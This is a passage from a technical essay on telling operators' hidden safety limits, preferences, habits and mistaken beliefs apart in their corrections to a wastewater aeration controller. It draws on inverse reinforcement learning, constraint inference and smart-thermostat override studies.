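Calculating the θ that would explain each past correction is a simple way to run the test. If B holds 1.5 at a price of 10, the implied θ is 22.5, and if B still holds 1.5 at a price of 20, it is 45. An operator's concern about ammonia should not double because electricity became more expensive. An implied θ that rises in proportion to the price therefore suggests a limit, and one that stays roughly constant suggests a different weighting.

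Price rises distinguish a hard limit from a different weighting much better than price falls do. With θ = 22.5, staying at 1.5 after the price doubles, instead of moving to 1.06, leaves B 2.57 units worse off. Accepting the controller's 1.70 after the price halves, instead of asking for 2.12, leaves B only 0.53 units worse off, which B might not bother to correct. Under the Boltzmann model, with only 1.5 and 1.06 to choose from, an operator with θ = 22.5 would stay at 1.5 after the price doubled only 7% of the time. An operator with a hard limit would always stay, so seeing B stay favours the limit by about 14 to 1. Seeing B accept 1.70 after the price halves favours it by only 1.6 to 1.

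For the test to work, B must make a fresh decision at each price, so a limit that B set months ago and forgot doesn't count. B must also know that the price has changed. An operator whose screen doesn't show the tariff, or who enters 1.5 out of habit, may hold 1.5 at every price without protecting anything.

### When the controller underestimates ammonia

The single number θ used so far combines a preference with a fact about the tank. It is the product θ = w·k, where k/s is the ammonia in the outflow in mg/L and w is the weight on each mg/L. If the controller uses w = 3 and k = 4.8, its predicted outflow ammonia is 4.0 mg/L at an oxygen setpoint of 1.2 and 3.2 mg/L at 1.5.

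B's choice of 1.5 can reveal at most the product, 22.5. An operator who accepts the controller's k needs a weight of about 4.69 to arrive at that product. An operator who shares the controller's weight of 3 needs a k of 7.5. The price test can't distinguish these operators, since both want 1.06 when the price doubles and 2.12 when it halves, but a laboratory measurement of the ammonia can:

| Explanation | Setpoint if the price doubles | Ammonia measured at 1.5 mg/L of oxygen |
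|---|---|---|
| Hidden limit | 1.50 mg/L | 3.2 mg/L |
| Higher weight on ammonia | 1.06 mg/L | 3.2 mg/L |
| Controller underestimates ammonia | 1.06 mg/L | 5.0 mg/L |

A measurement in between would suggest both that the controller's model of the tank is wrong and that B gives ammonia somewhat more weight than the controller does. For example, if the laboratory finds 4.0, k is 6, and B's weight must be 3.75 to give 22.5.

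One measurement may not be enough, because the best setpoint depends on how quickly ammonia falls as oxygen rises, not on the ammonia level itself. Suppose the real ammonia level at setpoint s is 7.5/s − 1.8. At 1.5 the laboratory measures 3.2, exactly as the controller predicted, so the model appears correct. But raising the setpoint from 1.2 to 1.5 removes 1.25 mg/L of ammonia, while the controller predicts a drop of only 0.8. B would be right to want more oxygen, but showing why would require measurements at two setpoints.

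The controller's model may also overestimate the blowers' power use. If they use 36% less than it assumes, the true p is 6.4 and the best setpoint is again 1.5. An electricity meter on the blowers would reveal this error, but ammonia samples would not.

Mistaking a modelling error for a preference can lead to the same error being corrected twice. Suppose an engineer responds to B's corrections by raising w to 4.69, and the tank runs at 1.5 as B wanted. A year later, somebody else notices that k is wrong and changes it to 7.5. θ is then 35.2, and the controller chooses 1.88 instead of 1.5.

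Constraint inference can rule out a different weighting and a wrong process model by assumption. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) confirms that most methods treat the objective as known, and Scobee and Sastry's method also takes a model of the process as given. Applied to B's corrections, such a method would infer a limit near 1.5 in all three cases, so its output is not evidence that a limit is the right explanation.

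### Recovering an objective when limits are binding

A binding limit also makes the objective harder to infer. If B refuses to go below 1.5, any θ up to 22.5 fits the choice of 1.5 equally well, including the controller's 14.4, so B might even weight ammonia less than the controller does.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this happens whenever a limit is binding. In their smallest example, someone chooses repeatedly between two options, and a rule caps the better one at 75% of the choices. That option is worth 2 units more, and the person's choices are slightly random, so without the rule they would choose it 88% of the time. An analyst who sees 75% and doesn't know about the rule infers an advantage of about 1.1, while one who knows about it can conclude only that the advantage is at least 1.1.

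The paper also examines when a learned objective will still work after conditions change. To get the right behaviour under every small change in the process and any change in the limits, the analyst must recover the objective exactly, apart from a constant added to every option. Behaviour under one set of conditions usually isn't enough for this if the objective could take any form. It can be enough if the analyst restricts the objective to a few features whose effects no combination of the limits could imitate. The paper gives a formula for checking this, but the formula requires a correct model of the process and a list of the limits.

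The experiment used a grid of 36 cells with rewards in two of them. The expert could spend no more than about 2% of the time in each of two restricted areas. The researchers inferred the rewards with and without taking these restrictions into account, and with either 20 adjustable features, which passed the check, or 36, which did not. They then measured how much reward a program lost by following the inferred objective:

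| How the rewards were inferred | Loss with the restrictions in place | Loss after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions included, 20 features | Practically none | Practically none |
| Restrictions included, 36 features | Practically none | 0.0017 |
| Restrictions ignored, 20 features | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Restrictions ignored, 36 features | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The last row is the most relevant to a plant. With enough features, an objective that ignored the restrictions could imitate them fairly well and would have passed a test under the original conditions, but it did worst of all once the restrictions were gone. An analyst could make the same mistake by fitting a flexible objective to operators' corrections and checking it only on more corrections from the same month.

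These results come from an ideal case. The researchers gave the method the restrictions and, for this comparison, the expert's exact behaviour instead of a sample. The theory also assumes an optimal expert and a finite set of states and actions. Real corrections are noisier and the limits are unknown, so identifying an operator's objective should be harder.

### Storing a limit as a penalty

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what goes wrong when a penalty replaces a limit. In their example, an expert takes a safe route that earns 1 over a route that earns 2 but passes through a dangerous place. A penalty of 1.5 on the dangerous place explains this choice, because it reduces the dangerous route's value to 0.5. If the rewards then change to 2.5 for the dangerous route and 0.5 for the safe one,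 the dangerous route is worth 1 after the penalty, and a program using the penalty takes it. A rule against entering the dangerous place would still keep the program on the safe route.

Tests in four small grids confirmed this. Each program learned in one version of a grid, then moved to another where random moves were twice as common and the reward at the goal was 2 to 15 times as large. Programs that carried over the penalties entered forbidden cells, while those that carried over the constraints learned to stay out. The guarantee covers only hard limits, and only places forbidden in both versions.

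Penalties do have the advantage of being easier to learn than constraints. The theoretical upper bound on the number of samples needed is larger for constraints by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which a reward is discounted for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the bound is about 100 times larger. This matters for a plant with only a few dozen corrections, but I think it is a poor reason to store a suspected safety limit as a penalty. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) similarly argues that a hard constraint is more useful than a softened one where safety is critical.

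Assuming a limit is also the safer guess for the tank. If B has a higher weight and an engineer installs a limit of 1.5, the plant wastes about 6% of B's total cost when the price doubles. If B is protecting a real limit and the engineer changes θ instead, the controller goes down to 1.06 and may damage whatever B was protecting.

### One limit shared by several tasks

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use differences between tasks to find a limit. Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. They assume that the tasks have different, known rewards but share the same constraint and the same process. Under one reward, an action the expert never takes may be forbidden, or the expert may have had no reason to take it. Each further task gives the expert a reason to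 do something new, which shows that more actions are allowed.

The method repeats two steps. First, a program learns the best behaviour for each task under the current guess at the constraint. Then the method looks for the constraint that best separates the program's behaviour from the experts', across all tasks together, and uses it as the next guess.

In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze and incurred a penalty for walking through walls. When the method used demonstrations of only one task, it inferred walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate set of walls from each task and then combining the ten sets also failed. When the method used the data from all ten tasks at once, it approximately recovered the real walls. A plant should likewise infer a limit from corrections pooled across tariffs, rather than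 infer one for each tariff and average them.

Kim and colleagues also state when the constraint can be recovered exactly. This requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must reduce the reward each expert earns. A grid of 36 cells with four possible moves would need 144 such policies. They consider this requirement too strict to be practical and prove a weaker result, that with enough randomly drawn tasks the learned constraint works well on average for new tasks of the same kind.

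The requirement that experts give something up is still useful for choosing data. At the tank, it rules out nights when energy is cheap, because a limit of 1.5 is binding only when the energy price is above 6.4.

Assuming that the rewards are known is a problem in a plant, where operators may weigh energy and ammonia differently. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (May 2026) drop this assumption in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method takes demonstrations from several kinds of expert, without labels showing who produced which. It groups the demonstrations, estimates a set of weights for each group, and then looks for states that no expert visited. It marks such a state as forbidden if doing so makes all the demonstrations together sufficiently more likely, then repeats the whole procedure.

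The test used grids in which one kind of expert preferred grass, another preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. On a 25-cell grid, the inferred constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. An error of 0.027 is equivalent to getting about 0.7 of the 25 cells wrong.

Sorting the experts into groups seems to have contributed little to the improvement over the older methods. Over 50 runs, the average error was 0.0267 when the method assumed one kind of expert and 0.0233 when it assumed two, but both varied by more than 0.03 between runs. Most of the improvement may therefore come from estimating the weights at all. The method also marked some harmless cells as forbidden because no expert had entered them. The user has to decide in advance how many kinds of expert there are.

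The underlying idea still works in a control room with several shifts. Suppose operators B and C have θ values of 25.6 and 14.4, and both refuse to go below 1.5. At a price of 5, B wants 2.26 and C wants 1.70. At a price of 20, their weights alone would give 1.13 and 0.85, but both hold 1.5. If operators disagree when power is cheap and agree when it is expensive, they probably share a limit, although a rule they all learned in training would produce the same pattern.

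### Tariffs, seasons and feed changes

Plant conditions vary a good deal even without deliberate experiments. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list different setpoints, feed compositions and process parameters among the reasons one plant can behave like several, and note that predictive controllers often have the wrong model as a result. Their method learns from historical records of several such modes, but the experts in those records are controllers, so the work doesn't test whether this variation can be used to tell people's reasons apart.

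Changes in electricity tariffs are the most useful variation for the tank because they do not affect the bacteria. But power is often most expensive in the evening, when households also send more ammonia to the plant, so an operator who holds 1.5 every evening may be responding to the load rather than the price. It is better to compare the same hours before and after a new electricity contract, or on days with similar loads and different prices.

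Seasons are better for finding modelling errors because they change the process. Cold water slows the bacteria, so suppose k rises from 4.8 in summer to 7.2 in winter while the controller uses 4.8 all year. An operator who shares the controller's weight accepts its setpoint in summer but wants 1.47 in winter. One with a weight of 4.69 wants 1.50 in summer and 1.84 in winter, and one who shares the controller's weight but has a limit of 1.5 holds 1.5 in both seasons. Corrections that start every November and stop every April therefore suggest that the controller's model ignores temperature. A change in the feed, such as a new factory discharging into the sewer, can reveal modelling errors in a similar way, and it often happens on a known date, so engineers can compare the corrections just before and after it.

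The limit itself may change with the seasons. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, trained a constraint-inference method on two simulated cars that avoided the same round obstacle. The method inferred a larger forbidden area for the car that could not steer or change speed as sharply, because that car had to start turning earlier. Similarly, if the tank recovers slowly from low oxygen in winter, operators may hold 1.5 in winter and 1.3 in summer to prevent the same harm. An analyst could mistake this for a change in their priorities.

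Qadri and colleagues suggest inferring a forbidden area under each set of dynamics and keeping only the part that all of them share. At the tank, that part would be everything below 1.3, which is closer to the level that causes harm. They have not yet tested the idea. A controller should not use 1.3 as its winter limit, since the tank may need the extra margin then.

### When a deliberate test is worth it

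If the tariff is flat and the load is steady, all three explanations lead to a setpoint of 1.5, so nobody needs to choose between them. A test is worthwhile when conditions are about to change, the explanations imply different setpoints under the new conditions, and past records can't show which one is right. A plant about to move to a tariff that doubles in the evening is an example.

Extra laboratory samples come first because they require no change to the process. If they match the controller's prediction at 1.5 but the engineers still suspect the slope, they can alternate the setpoint between 1.5 and 2.0 and compare the ammonia. The controller predicts a fall of 0.8 mg/L, while a tank with a k of 7.5 would show a fall of 1.25 mg/L. If daily averages scatter by 0.5 mg/L, the difference between those predictions reaches two standard errors after about ten days at each setpoint. Under the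 controller's formula, each day at 2.0 costs about 11% more than a day at 1.5.

Engineers can run the price test without lowering the oxygen, because it requires only B's decision. They can show B the proposal of 1.06 for an expensive evening and ask whether to accept it, while the tank stays at 1.5. B's answer is weaker evidence than a decision that takes effect, because B bears no consequences for it. But if B refuses, the engineers can ask what would happen at 1.06, and B may name the limit. They should not look for a hidden limit by lowering the oxygen until something goes wrong. If the limit is real, doing this violates it, and slow damage to the bacteria might not appear until afterwards.

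## Telling a preference from noise, habit and misunderstanding

When we use the price test and the laboratory samples, we assume that operator B chose 1.5 mg/L for a reason that concerns the tank. But B may have mistyped, followed a routine, or expected the ammonia to respond sooner than it does. None of these is a reason to change the controller's objective, and each tends to leave a different pattern in the log.

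| Explanation | Typical pattern | Example at the aeration tank | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Corrections have no steady direction, and operators soon reverse them | 1.2 becomes 1.4, then 1.1, then 1.2, while ammonia stays the same | A response to something missing from the record |
| Habit | Corrections follow the clock or the shift, whatever the process is doing | 1.5 at 22:00 every night | A danger that exists only at night |
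| Misunderstanding | The operator overshoots, then undoes part of the change | 1.2 becomes 2.2, then 1.5 an hour later | A planned burst of extra air |
| Forgotten limit | The limit outlives its cause | A lower limit set for a storm is still there two weeks later | A lasting cause that nobody wrote down |

Noise is the easiest to rule out. If B's corrections were random, increases and decreases would be equally likely, and nine or more out of ten would be upward only about 1% of the time. A mixture of increases and decreases is weaker evidence for noise, because B may be raising the oxygen when ammonia is high and lowering it when ammonia is low. Similarly, the Rotterdam operators sometimes sped up a vibrating fan and sometimes slowed it down, but they had the same aim each time.

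Overshooting is harder to interpret because B may have planned it. A planned burst of air should look much the same each time, whereas an operator who misjudges the tank's delay should overshoot less with experience.

### What people do with thermostats

Someone who turns up a thermostat at home also changes the setpoint of a running controller, and researchers have logs from far more homes than control rooms. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) uses five-minute records from about 27,000 smart thermostats whose owners had agreed to share their data. It concentrates on about 1,400 single-occupant homes, so that each change can be attributed to one person. The average occupant made 0.9 manual changes a day.

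One study measured how long people put up with a setting by timing the gap between a setpoint change and the next manual change. It included only cases where motion sensors suggested that the person had been at home throughout. Among manual changes that increased energy use, half of the 2°F changes came within 28 minutes, and half of the 8°F changes came within 15. Noise or a fixed routine would give people no reason to make large changes sooner, so this suggests that many of them were responding to discomfort.

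The exact delays are less reliable. The analysis left out changes made after more than two hours, so it shows only how quickly people objected when they did so within that time. About a quarter of all the changes came within ten minutes, when the temperature in many houses would hardly have changed. Kane and Sharma suggest that these people noticed the new setting or knew the schedule.

More than half of the manual changes replaced a setting that the same person had entered earlier. Only about 30% replaced the scheduled "home" or "sleep" settings. An analyst who treated every change as an objection to the automatic schedule would therefore be wrong about most of them. An analyst studying a plant could make the same mistake by comparing each entry with the previous setpoint without checking who had entered it.

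Some of these people may have misunderstood the thermostat. A common mistake is to treat it like a valve and expect a higher setting to heat the house faster. Most home heating just switches on and off, so setting the thermostat to 80°F doesn't get the house to 70°F any sooner than setting it to 70°F. Someone who makes this mistake sets the temperature too high, gets too hot and turns it back down.

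Kane and Sharma looked for this by counting further changes after an initial one:

| Behaviour after a manual change | Share of users | Kane and Sharma's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| More than one further change in a row | About 20% | Treats the thermostat as a valve |
| One further change | 52% | Understands it, but misjudged the comfortable temperature |
| No further change within an hour | About 28% | Understands it |

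They consider this consistent with earlier research, which found that about 30% of people use the valve theory. But they didn't survey the users, and repeated changes are ambiguous. A person who moves from 68 to 69 to 70 to 71 may be searching carefully for a comfortable temperature, while one who goes from 68 to 78 and back to 70 looks much more like someone using the valve theory. Counting only the changes puts the first person in the 20% and the second in the 52%. The direction and size of each change would be a better guide.

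Ge and Ho (2017), in *Energy Consumption and Habit Formation*, studied minute-by-minute data from more than 60,000 thermostats. The median user overrode the programme only once every nine days, and settings were highly correlated with earlier ones. Ge and Ho call this persistence a habit, but it could also come from a stable preference or from users not bothering to change the setting. People who had just made a change were more likely to make another, although Ge and Ho had expected that one active choice might satisfy them for a while. Corrections therefore come in runs, which is another reason not to count each one as independent evidence.

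### Separating routine from discomfort

Thermostat changes are most common on weekday mornings and in the evenings, when people tend to leave, come home or go to bed. Some of these changes are probably routine. Sharma's (2025) dissertation, *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications*, tries to separate routine changes from those caused by discomfort.

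The method first calculates how often a person changes the thermostat at each time of day. If someone often changes it at 07:00, a change at that time has a high probability of being routine. The method then fits a model of discomfort to all the changes and uses it to estimate the probability that discomfort caused each one. Finally, it discards every change that is more likely to be routine than caused by discomfort, and refits the model to the rest.

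Sharma compares three models of discomfort. In the simplest, people act after a fixed delay. In another, they act when the temperature leaves their comfort zone. Sharma's own proposal is that discomfort accumulates. For someone who is too warm, it amounts to

F = m·(previous F) + (T − C)

where T is the room temperature, C is the comfortable temperature and m is the fraction of earlier discomfort that the person still feels. The person changes the thermostat when F passes a threshold, and F returns to zero when they leave.

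Suppose m is 0.9 and the threshold is 10. If a room is 8°F too warm, F passes the threshold at the second time step. If it is 2°F too warm, F passes at the seventh. At 0.9°F too warm, F levels off at 9 and the person never acts. An operator might similarly tolerate slightly high ammonia for an hour but respond immediately to a sharp rise. An analyst looking for one fixed ammonia threshold could mistake this operator's corrections for noise.

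The results in Sharma's dissertation give the idea little support, though it is plausible. Sharma tested the models on thermostats with at least 25 manual changes each and scored their predictions using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and the area under the curve (AUC). MCC is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. AUC is the chance that a model scores a moment when someone made a change higher than one when nobody did. Sharma's AUC figures appear to be percentages, in which case guessing scores 50.

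| Model, after discarding routine changes | MCC | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 0.098 | 38.95 |
| Comfort zone | 0.11 | 47.09 |
| Accumulated discomfort | 0.096 | 49.40 |

Sharma prefers the accumulated-discomfort model because it has the highest AUC, but that AUC, 49.40, is about what guessing would achieve. The comfort-zone model did slightly better by MCC. Sharma acknowledges that the results do not establish which of the two is better, and that the scoring was strict. The scoring treated every five-minute interval separately, so a prediction five minutes early counted as both a false alarm and a miss.

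Discarding the changes classed as routine raised the MCC of all three models, but this doesn't prove that those changes were routine. The method removes changes that the discomfort model explains poorly, and Sharma describes removing them from the test data as well as the training data. This would tend to raise the score even if none of the removed changes were routine.

A simulation provides better evidence, because Sharma knew the reason for every change. When discomfort drove every change, the method recovered the correct value of m, 0.9. When routine changes were mixed in, the estimate fell to 0.4. The filter then identified 170 of the 769 routine changes, with only two false alarms, and the estimate rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. Habits can therefore badly distort an estimated preference, and removing even some of the routine changes may help. But the filter missed 78% of them, even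 though the simulated people did follow the clock.

The share of real changes that were routine is unclear. The dissertation gives 50%, but also says the filter removed few changes from most homes.

Sharma also found that a single model for all the homes had an MCC of only 0.002, while separate models for each home reached 0.23. An earlier chapter reports 0.064 for a similar calculation, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The dissertation then reports an MCC of 49.40 after discarding routine changes, but the maximum possible MCC is 1. The table gives the same number as the AUC, so this is probably a copying error.

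### How far homes resemble control rooms

Houses and aeration tanks both respond slowly, so it is easy to overshoot. Their logs usually record a new setpoint but not the reason for it. The patterns found in homes are therefore worth looking for in a plant.

The percentages probably don't carry over to plant operators, so the 20% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many operators treat an oxygen setpoint as a valve. Operators have training, watch many variables and answer to an employer and a regulator for the results, while a householder mostly has to keep one person comfortable. Home thermostats also tend to follow a schedule that the householder can edit, whereas a plant's controller may calculate a new setpoint every few minutes.

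Operators also share the plant with colleagues, so a shared office is a closer comparison than a home with one occupant. *Modeling and Simulating Thermostat Behaviors of Office Occupants* (2022) reports preliminary evidence that personal values such as agreeableness affect thermostat changes beyond what comfort explains. An operator who accepts the controller's 1.2 may agree with it or just not want to upset the next shift.

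### Ten shift starts

Suppose the record covers ten of operator B's shift starts, four of them with high ammonia. B raised the oxygen setpoint at all four of those and at four of the other six.

If B is responding to ammonia, suppose the chance of an increase is 0.9 when ammonia is high and 0.1 otherwise. If B is following a habit, the chance is 0.8 whatever the ammonia level.

| What happened | Shift starts | Chance of each under preference | Chance of each under habit |
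|---|---|---|---|
| High ammonia, setpoint raised | 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Other ammonia, setpoint raised | 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Other ammonia, setpoint unchanged | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Multiplying the chances gives 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ = 0.000053 for preference and 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.0067 for habit, so the data are about 126 times as likely under habit as under preference.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the six shifts without high ammonia. The four with high ammonia favour preference by only 1.6 to 1, because both explanations predict that B will raise the oxygen in those shifts. An analyst who looked only at shifts with an ammonia alarm would see B raise the oxygen every time and might conclude that B cared a lot about ammonia.

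The ratio also depends heavily on the assumed chance of 0.1. If B worried about ammonia well below the alarm level and raised the setpoint on 30% of the other shifts, the data would favour habit by only 2.6 to 1. Before using a figure like 126 to 1, the analyst should recalculate it with several reasonable values for that chance, preferably chosen before looking at the corrections.

Even if 0.1 is right, the result shows only that high ammonia doesn't explain B's corrections. Suppose all ten shifts began at 22:00, and nobody is on site overnight to restart a blower if it trips. B may raise the oxygen to leave a reserve in the tank. This real constraint could also lead B to raise the setpoint on 80% of nights regardless of ammonia. The data would then have the same probability under this constraint as under habit, 0.0067, so they could not distinguish the two.

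To separate habit from the constraint, the analyst needs to observe B at the same time of night without the danger. Suppose a technician stays on site for four nights, which reduces the nightly chance of an increase to 0.1 if B is protecting against a blower failure. If B still raises the setpoint every night, the evidence favours habit by about 4,100 to 1. If B leaves it alone every night, the evidence favours the constraint by about 410 to 1. The test works only if B knows that the technician is there.

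Both explanations can also be true at different times. B may have started raising the setpoint because of an unreliable blower and kept doing it after engineers replaced the blower.

### Comparisons between shifts

If operators rotate between shifts, the analyst can check whether a correction follows the person or the hour. The percentages in this invented example are how often each operator raises the setpoint when ammonia is normal:

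| Operator B, days | Operator B, nights | Operator C, days | Operator C, nights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% | Something personal to B |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% | A night-time constraint or a shared routine |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 10% | B's own night-time habit, or a danger that C has missed |

The comparison should use shifts with similar loads and the same equipment running. Otherwise an operator who happened to work during several storms may look unusually cautious.

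If several operators make the same change, it is less likely to be a personal quirk, but they may all have learned the same unnecessary routine from one supervisor. A change that only one operator makes may still have a good reason, because an experienced operator may have noticed a problem that the others missed.

Differences between households can matter much more than the weather. Ge and Ho tried to explain when people changed their thermostats from one day to the next. Changes in outdoor temperature and the date explained only 2% of the variation. Adding a separate baseline for each household raised this to 13%, which still left most of the variation unexplained.

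Splitting the data by person, however, can leave too little for each. *Individual Data Sparsity in Smart Thermostat Big Data*, which used data from more than 100,000 thermostats, found that a single model for everyone predicted very poorly, but dividing people into too many groups left too little data per group. A plant with five operators and 40 corrections has an average of eight per person. Separating days from nights as well cuts that to four, so it makes sense to test one suspected difference at a time.

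### Limits that nobody removed

A forgotten limit is hard to recognize because it stays in place without further action. The refinery operator who restored a limit after 12 hours clearly remembered it. If the limit had stayed for a month, no one could tell from the log alone whether operators still wanted it.

The analyst can first look for a cause that began shortly before an operator set the limit, such as an alarm, a storm or a faulty instrument. If the limit outlasted the cause, operators may have forgotten to remove it. This is more likely if the limit hasn't been binding since the cause ended, because operators would have had little reason to notice it.

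A limit's survival is evidence that people still want it only if they would have removed it otherwise. Suppose an unnecessary limit has a 60% chance of being noticed and removed at each shift handover. Its chance of surviving three handovers is 0.4³, or 6.4%. A limit that people still want would always survive, so survival favours the limit being wanted by about 16 to 1. If the chance of removal at each handover is only 10%, the ratio falls to 1.4 to 1. If nobody reviews the limits, even a year of survival is very little evidence that they are wanted.

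Many thermostats avoid this problem by letting a manual setting expire. In Kane and Sharma's data, a change could last two hours, four hours, until the next scheduled event, or indefinitely. A plant could do the same with temporary limits that are safe to remove automatically. An operator who re-enters an expired limit has made a new decision, which is much better evidence of a preference than a limit that stayed in place by default.

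### Corrections that no available objective explains

Sometimes the controller's objective has no term for what the operator cares about. The usual methods still choose the weights that fit best, even if they fit badly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes estimating how well any of the available objectives explains a person's behaviour, and learning less from it when none explains it well.

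They add one number, β, to the Boltzmann model. For the tank, the model becomes

P(s) ∝ exp(−β·J(s))

A high β means the operator's choices are close to the best ones under the objective J, while a β of zero means they look random. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights and call it *situational confidence*. If β is low for every possible set of weights, none of the objectives explains the behaviour well. As in the ordinary Boltzmann model, the weights need a fixed scale.

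Suppose B makes four corrections under the same recorded conditions, to 1.5, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.7. With the energy price fixed at 10, an ammonia weight θ of about 25.6 fits them well, and the best estimate of β is about 16. If B instead corrects to 0.9, 1.6, 1.1 and 2.4, no θ fits well, and the estimate of β falls to about 0.2. The low β does not show whether B is acting randomly or responding to something the record leaves out.

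With a robot arm, a single correction can be enough to estimate β. The robot works out the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows about. If the robot knows only about height and the person pushes mostly sideways, most of the effort seems wasted, so height was probably not the reason for the push. Bobu and colleagues used earlier pushes with known reasons to convert this efficiency into a probability that the robot's features explain the correction. The robot then makes roughly the usual feature-difference update, multiplied by that probability:

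w = w₀ − η·q·[Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)]

where q is the probability that the correction is explained. At q = 1 this is the ordinary update, and at q = 0 the weights don't change. For B's move from 1.2 to 1.6 with a step size of 10, the ordinary update raises θ by 2.1, while q = 0.1 reduces that to 0.2.

Twelve people tested the method by correcting a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot had no feature for what they were correcting. In those tasks, estimating the confidence brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one than the ordinary update did (p = 0.001). When the robot had the right feature, the difference was not significant. Participants reported less unintended learning, but they did not feel that the robot understood them better. This is to be expected, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning something wrong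 but does not teach it what the person wanted.

The method can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. In another test, people guided the arm to keep a cup away from their bodies. The robot's features included distance from a laptop but not distance from the person's body, and some of the paths happened to avoid both. For one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. The same error could easily occur at the tank. Air also keeps the tank mixed, so an operator who raises the setpoint to stop solids from settling will appear to care about ammonia.

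The method gets less information from a tank with one setpoint than from a robot arm. An operator can enter 1.6 in only one way, so no entry looks inefficient, and some θ will explain almost any single correction. The method can infer low confidence only from several corrections that are inconsistent with each other.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could either ignore unexplained corrections or stop and ask about them. In a plant, asking is better because an unexplained correction may be the first sign of a hidden constraint.

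### Operators with mistaken beliefs about the process

An operator can also make poor corrections because they misunderstand the process. Someone who expects ammonia to respond within 15 minutes will raise the setpoint again if it hasn't improved after 20. That second increase would make sense if the tank responded as quickly as the operator thinks.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for inferring people's goals when they may misunderstand the system they are controlling. It assumes that people act almost optimally according to their own beliefs about how the system behaves. The method first finds the beliefs that best explain people's actions in tasks whose goals are known, then uses those beliefs to interpret the same people's actions when the goal is unknown.

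The method needs several known tasks. With only one, any action could fit the assumption that the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. Requiring the same belief to fit the person's behaviour in other tasks greatly narrows the possibilities.

In the main experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as separate tasks. People often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. Analysis with the method showed that their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game. The method then estimated where each player expected an action to take the craft and chose the action that would actually take it there. This help significantly increased the rate of successful landings. Players' average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose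 from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This shows that the estimated beliefs were useful, but the players' goal was already known. Reddy and colleagues used only simulated people in a grid to test whether the method could recover an unknown goal. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards when the simulated people had mistaken beliefs. Estimating the beliefs first gave accurate rewards, while estimating the beliefs and rewards together did much worse.

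A plant could apply the idea with a training simulator. Suppose the instructor tells B to use the controller's weight of 3 for each mg/L of ammonia, at an energy price of 10. In the simulator, ammonia at setpoint s is k/s with k = 4.8, so the best setpoint is √(3·4.8/10) = 1.2. If B chooses 1.5, B may believe that k is 7.5, or may have ignored the assigned weight and used a personal one.

A second exercise with a weight of 6 would help tell these apart. An operator who uses the assigned weight and believes that k is 7.5 should choose 2.12, while one who ignores the weight should choose 1.5 again.

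If B chooses 2.12, the analyst can reinterpret B's correction to 1.6 on the real tank, which implies a θ of 25.6. With the controller's k of 4.8, B's weight on ammonia would be 5.3, which is 78% higher than the controller's. With B's own k of 7.5, it would be only 3.4, or 14% higher. If the controller's k is correct, giving the controller B's weight would raise its setpoint only from 1.2 to 1.28, so most of B's correction came from a mistaken belief about k.

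The controller's model may be wrong, rather than B. Engineers may have built the simulator from that same model, and B may know from experience that the real tank contains more ammonia than the controller or the simulator predicts. The analyst should compare both values of k with laboratory measurements before deciding that B is wrong.

### The limits of inferring preferences from behaviour

Every method so far assumes something about how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that such assumptions are unavoidable. They describe a person as a combination of a *reward*, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which is how the person chooses actions to get it. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and many combinations produce the same behaviour.

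Suppose B would always choose the setpoint that minimizes J with θ = 25.6. Here are four explanations:

| What B wants | How B chooses |
|---|---|
| The lowest possible J | Picks the best setpoint |
| The highest possible J | Always picks the worst setpoint for that aim |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed rule |
| To do exactly what B does | Picks whatever satisfies that wish immediately |

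All four predict the same setpoint at every energy price and ammonia level, so neither the price test nor any amount of further data can separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. An observer who makes no assumptions about the planner therefore learns nothing about the reward. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, under some possible reward the loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

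Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to identify what B wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A program that produces B's behaviour needs only a few extra instructions to become a fixed rule with no reward, and adding two minus signs to the sensible explanation turns it into one in which B wants the worst outcome and always fails to get it. They also argue that an explanation people would find reasonable is likely to be more complex than the fixed rule, since it has to specify which of B's actions are mistakes.

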